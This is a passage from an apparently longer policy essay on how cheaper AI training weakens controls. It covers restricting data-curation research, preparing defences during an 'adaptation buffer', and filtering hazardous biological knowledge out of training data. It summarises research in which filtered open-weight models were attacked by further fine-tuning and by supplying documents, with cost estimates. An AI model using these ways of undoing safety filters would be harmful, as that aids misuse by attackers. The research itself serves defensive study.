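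Data curation would be especially hard to police. The draft's list of restricted research doesn't mention it, but a method with a large multiplier would seem to belong in the first category. The September 2026 experiment used runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that would require approval. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of that size in under half an hour. Runs this small would stay under the compute limit, so enforcement would depend on monitoring the people who do the research.

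Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary expertise. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that tens of millions of people know the basics. They also concede that a project with a few researchers and common hardware might escape notice. AI agents like Prime Intellect's, mentioned earlier, further weaken the assumption, because a count of researchers leaves out the work that agents do.

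The word "dramatically" is also a problem. A 1.5-fold saving is hardly dramatic, but three that don't overlap multiply to about 3.4-fold, which is more than a year of progress at the draft's rate. A rule strict enough to catch such ordinary improvements would also cover much routine text cleaning, including work by people building translation or medical systems.

American law has precedents for such restrictions, but they are not encouraging. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Until 1996 export rules treated some cryptography as a weapon and held back its use by private companies. *Do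 AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because a bomb requires enriched uranium. Research on training data does not depend on a comparable material.

The draft needs political support, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge did not exist when they wrote it. They therefore also describe stages that begin with measures to build confidence between governments.

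### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce forever. A policy aimed at the frontier can focus on a few very large training runs, but one aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in anybody's garden. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

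Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and when it is widely available. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and using the best models to work on defensive software. For biological attacks, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as illustrations and claims no expertise in either field.

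Pilz and colleagues gave similar advice in 2023. They want governments to make leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Governments could then pay for defences, or control the laboratory equipment that an attacker would need besides a model. Where no defence seems possible, they suggest acting early to stop the capability from spreading, if necessary with a moratorium on specific research.

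Bernardi and colleagues sort defensive measures by when they take effect. If terrorists want to use AI to shut down a city's electricity, governments can make the attempt harder or riskier, for example by agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders. Utilities can use AI to find and repair flaws so that an attempt fails. If an attack still succeeds, hospitals with backup generators and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can limit the damage. None of this requires knowing who has which model, and much of it would help against attacks that don't involve AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe the work as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice and checking whether it worked.

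The lags given earlier, from about three months for general ability to six or seven for cyber skills, are the best available measure of how long society has to prepare, but they are imperfect. They start when a closed model becomes public, though its developer may have had the capability for some time before that, and forecasts can give even earlier warning. In 2025 Toner thought that this buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, so governments that took the warning seriously have had more than a year. The lags end when open weights appear, but attackers may need more time to learn how to use them.

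Six months is enough to repair a lot of software. For example, browser makers could fairly quickly shorten the delay between publishing security fixes and delivering them to users, which Lee's test exploited. But rebuilding the security of a country's utilities or developing a new class of vaccine would probably take longer. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood.

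Toner concedes that the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together. She would lengthen the buffer where possible, for instance by delaying open releases of the most capable models, so her position allows temporary restrictions. Scher and colleagues go further and consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one AI-enabled technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They cite biological weapons as a possible example. No measurements support this prediction, but the history of defence in biology gives some reason to take it seriously. Toner doesn't apply her argument to AI that escapes human control, so she and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

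Preparation remains useful even if the estimates of efficiency progress are wrong. If training costs fall faster than estimated, there is less time to prepare, and if they fall more slowly, the defences are ready early. Governments may also find it easier to cooperate on defence than on limiting their own AI industries, a possibility that members of an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue discuss in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

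### Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

Curation can also make models safer. Unlike a quality filter, a safety filter removes text on a dangerous subject even when it is well written. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned about biological threats would be hard to make dangerous.

The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, then checks the rest and rejects those that are actually about the dangerous subject. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is under 1% of the compute used for training and would cost roughly $8,500 at the price used here.

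O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list had flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To imitate an attacker, they trained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times more than models whose developers had added protection after ordinary training.

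This is good evidence that filtering beats the usual safeguards for open-weight models, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. By the usual formula, training such a model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs around $25. The main difficulty would be collecting the text, and an attacker who managed that could afford to train for much longer than the researchers did.

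Filtered models can also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A second technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. The test uses multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and even the unfiltered model answered only about half of them correctly. Nobody can infer from these results how a far larger model would behave, since it might work out missing facts from ordinary biology.

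Later work suggests that filtering may become more effective with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, filtering was equivalent to cutting the compute used to learn medicine about 7,000-fold.

Bernardi and colleagues note that filtering virology out of a model could hinder students and scientists who fight disease. To address this, developers might release the filtered model's weights to everyone and offer the unfiltered one only to screened users.

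A safety filter also protects only the models whose developers choose to use it. Anyone with $47,000 could repeat the *Deep Ignorance* training run without the filter. Training an unfiltered model as strong as the best open-weight ones would cost millions of dollars, so filtering gradually becomes less useful as training gets more efficient.

Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, illustrates the argument for controlling the most dangerous data as well as the models. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) partly restored the missing abilities by training the model further on viral sequences, which they could do because such sequences are public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes security levels for biological data, similar to those for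 laboratories. Most data would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the small part that would most help a model to design or enhance a pathogen.

Such controls can do little about data that thousands of people have already copied. They could work for new experimental results, which come from a limited number of laboratories, often with public funding that can carry conditions. They would slow some research on vaccines and treatments, and officials would have to judge which results are dangerous before anyone has trained a model on them. No experiment has yet measured how much protection they would provide. Their main attraction is that they don't depend on the price of compute, because cheaper training doesn't help somebody who lacks the data.
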